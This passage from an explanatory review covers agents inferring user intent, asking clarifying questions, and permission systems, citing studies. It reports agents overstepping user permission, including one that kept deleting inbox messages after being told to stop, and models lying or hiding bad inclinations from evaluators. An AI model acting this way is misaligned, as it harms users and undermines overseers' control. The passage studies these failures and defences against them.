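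Limiting what a system knows about its user seems more practical. An assistant that manages files needs to know what its user is trying to do and what they permit, but it has little need to know their fears or which arguments they tend to fall for. The two kinds of knowledge overlap, though. An agent that notices a shop owner's false belief about failed payments can correct the belief or exploit it.

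Developers could also change what a model tends to do with its knowledge. The newest models in Ackerman's game lied less, even though newer models generally did better at tracking what others believed. Evidence from humans also suggests that how well someone understands others need not determine how they use that skill. Street cites findings that children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, but also that the ringleaders among bullies have better theory of mind than their followers and victims.

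Developers take a risk if they rely on a model having good inclinations, because a model that understands its evaluators well can more easily hide bad ones. However, agents may need theory of mind to recognise that somebody is trying to manipulate them. Detecting manipulation may be easier than carrying it out, which would give defenders an advantage, but this is still a conjecture.

### Asking the user and looking for evidence

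An agent can ask its user instead of relying entirely on its own guess. In Zhang and colleagues' authorization tests, agents exceeded what the user had permitted in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user and 21.6% of runs where they didn't. Consulting may not have caused this difference, since careful models may both ask more and overstep less, and agents may have asked mainly when the limit was easy to see. The overall rate was 19.2%, which implies that agents consulted the user in just under a third of runs. Even if consulting caused the whole difference, making every agent ask would lower the rate only to about 14%.

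In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) tested how well coding agents ask questions. They made 750 programming problems ambiguous by removing the goal, removing technical requirements, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. GPT-4o solved 89.0% of problems with clear instructions and 8.9% with ambiguous instructions when it couldn't ask questions. Vague terms lowered its success the most, to 6.7%. Even an expert can't reliably guess a deleted goal, so these figures mostly show how much the missing information matters.

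When agents could ask questions over several turns, GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing requirements, while Aider, a coding tool running GPT-5, recovered 39.6%. How well an agent asks questions may therefore depend on the software around the model as well as on the model itself.

Questions take up the user's time, so Li and colleagues also calculate a score that gives less credit for requirements the agent recovers late:

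Score = (1/n) Σᵢ 1 / log₂(tᵢ + 1)

Here *n* is the number of missing requirements and *tᵢ* is the turn in which the agent clarified requirement *i*. The sum covers only the requirements it clarified. A requirement clarified in the first turn counts as 1, in the second as 0.63, and in the third as 0.5. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder recovered almost the same share of requirements (64.3% and 64.0%), but Qwen2.5-Coder took an average of 2.4 turns and scored about 0.37, while Qwen3-Coder took 1.6 and scored about 0.46. Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask one question, wait for the reply, and only then identify what else was missing. GPT5-Coder usually asked its questions together.

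Every problem in the test was ambiguous, and the prompt encouraged agents to ask questions. The results therefore can't show whether agents would ask needless questions when instructions were clear, or whether they would ask at all without encouragement. Claude Code seldom asked in the real sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected.

An agent can also look for the answer itself. In TiGanEval, agents met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when they could treat the instruction as evidence of what the user wanted than when they had to follow it literally. Prompting an agent to do this is easy and doesn't interrupt anyone. But the comparison overstates the benefit, because agents aren't normally told to follow instructions literally. The method also relies on the agent's judgement about the user, so an agent encouraged to look beyond the instruction may do more than the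 user permitted.

### Permission rules

Software can also block actions that a user has not permitted, so that less depends on the agent's judgement. An instruction alone may not prevent those actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

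Yan compared three permission systems with 113 people who had no software background. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the actions that a reviewing model referred to them. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

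| | User decides every action | Model refers some actions to the user | User writes rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules protected people least because most of them left the decision until the agent asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. They had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead in this group.

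Participants approved 24 of the 56 proposed actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take. Other approvals may have done no harm, since a user may be glad of an unrequested call to the airport. Participants also felt about equally in control under all three systems, so they were poor judges of how well each one protected them. The simulation had no real consequences and the three systems differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show that writing rules made people more permissive.

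The reviewing model referred all seven actions that went beyond the task to the users, who approved 46.1% of them. In this small, scripted test, the model detected that these actions exceeded the task, and those that went ahead did so because users approved them.

Approvals like these make asking less valuable. In the backup example, asking was worth 9 points because the user always gave the right answer. Suppose instead that the cautious agent asks for approval to delete all the backups, and that users who want to keep some of them approve anyway 40% of the time. That is about how often Yan's participants approved actions beyond the task when they had to decide every action. Asking is then worth

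−1 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50) = 1.8

This is still much better than the −8 for deleting everything without asking, but most of the benefit is gone. Asking an open question, such as which backups the user wants to keep, might work better than asking for approval, because the user has to think about the files to answer it.

Rules also need a way to identify which of an agent's actions they cover. Yan built a program in which a language model sorts an agent's tools into categories. In a test of "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

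Other systems use a model to judge whether each action is within the user's permission. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) cites a stress test in which one product's automatic mode approved most out-of-scope actions. It also reports that such a checker does better with an explicit description of what the user permits. Giving the checker more information about the files or systems an action would affect doesn't always help.

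*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when a prompt states the limits, an agent can match its actions against the text instead of inferring what is allowed. This spoils a test of inference but helps in practical use. However, it relies on users to state the limits, and they rarely list everything that is off-limits.

### Training a model to notice misunderstandings

Even someone who asks good questions has to notice when there is something to ask about. Zhu and colleagues tried to train a model to notice this, using recorded conversations in which one person guides another along a route and each has a different map. If the guide's map shows two landmarks with the same name and the follower's shows only one, both people may be confident while thinking of different places.

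For each mention of a landmark, the researchers estimated what the speaker meant, what the listener understood, and what each thought the other had in mind. GPT-5 supplied the estimates of what each thought about the other. They then calculated the risk of a misunderstanding:

Risk = 0.15*u* + 0.20*c* + 0.30*h* + 0.35*v*

Here *u* measures how uncertain the listener's reply is, *c* measures open contradiction or attempts to clear up a problem, *h* is the danger from differences between the maps, and *v* is the conflict between the two people's beliefs, including their beliefs about each other. The researchers chose the weights by hand, but changing them by up to 20% did not alter their main conclusions. Their method found 65% of the misunderstandings in the test conversations, compared with 26% when it left out beliefs about the other person's beliefs.

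The researchers used this risk to train a model to intervene, for example by asking for clarification. They measured success with F1, a score that combines precision (the share of interventions that were needed) with recall (the share of needed interventions that the model made):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ordinary preference training gave an F1 of 0.344, and two methods that used the risk gave 0.416 and 0.417. But the untrained model scored 0.410 when its prompt included the same summary of the relevant beliefs, and around 0.5 when the prompt also contained five worked examples. The two methods therefore seem mainly to have avoided the damage that ordinary preference training did, without adding much skill. Removing the summary lowered both methods' scores by about 0.07, and in live use an assistant would have to produce the summary itself.

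A third method produced a model that intervened every time and had the highest F1 of all, 0.603. An intervention was needed in 120 of the 278 test cases, so always intervening gave a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.43, which is enough for a high F1. Users would find an assistant that interrupted them at every step unbearable, so anyone who trains agents to ask questions needs a measure that penalises needless questions more heavily.

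Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the same method to find and exploit misunderstandings. To ask questions at the right time, a model needs a good deal of information about its user's beliefs, and Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation applies to that information too.
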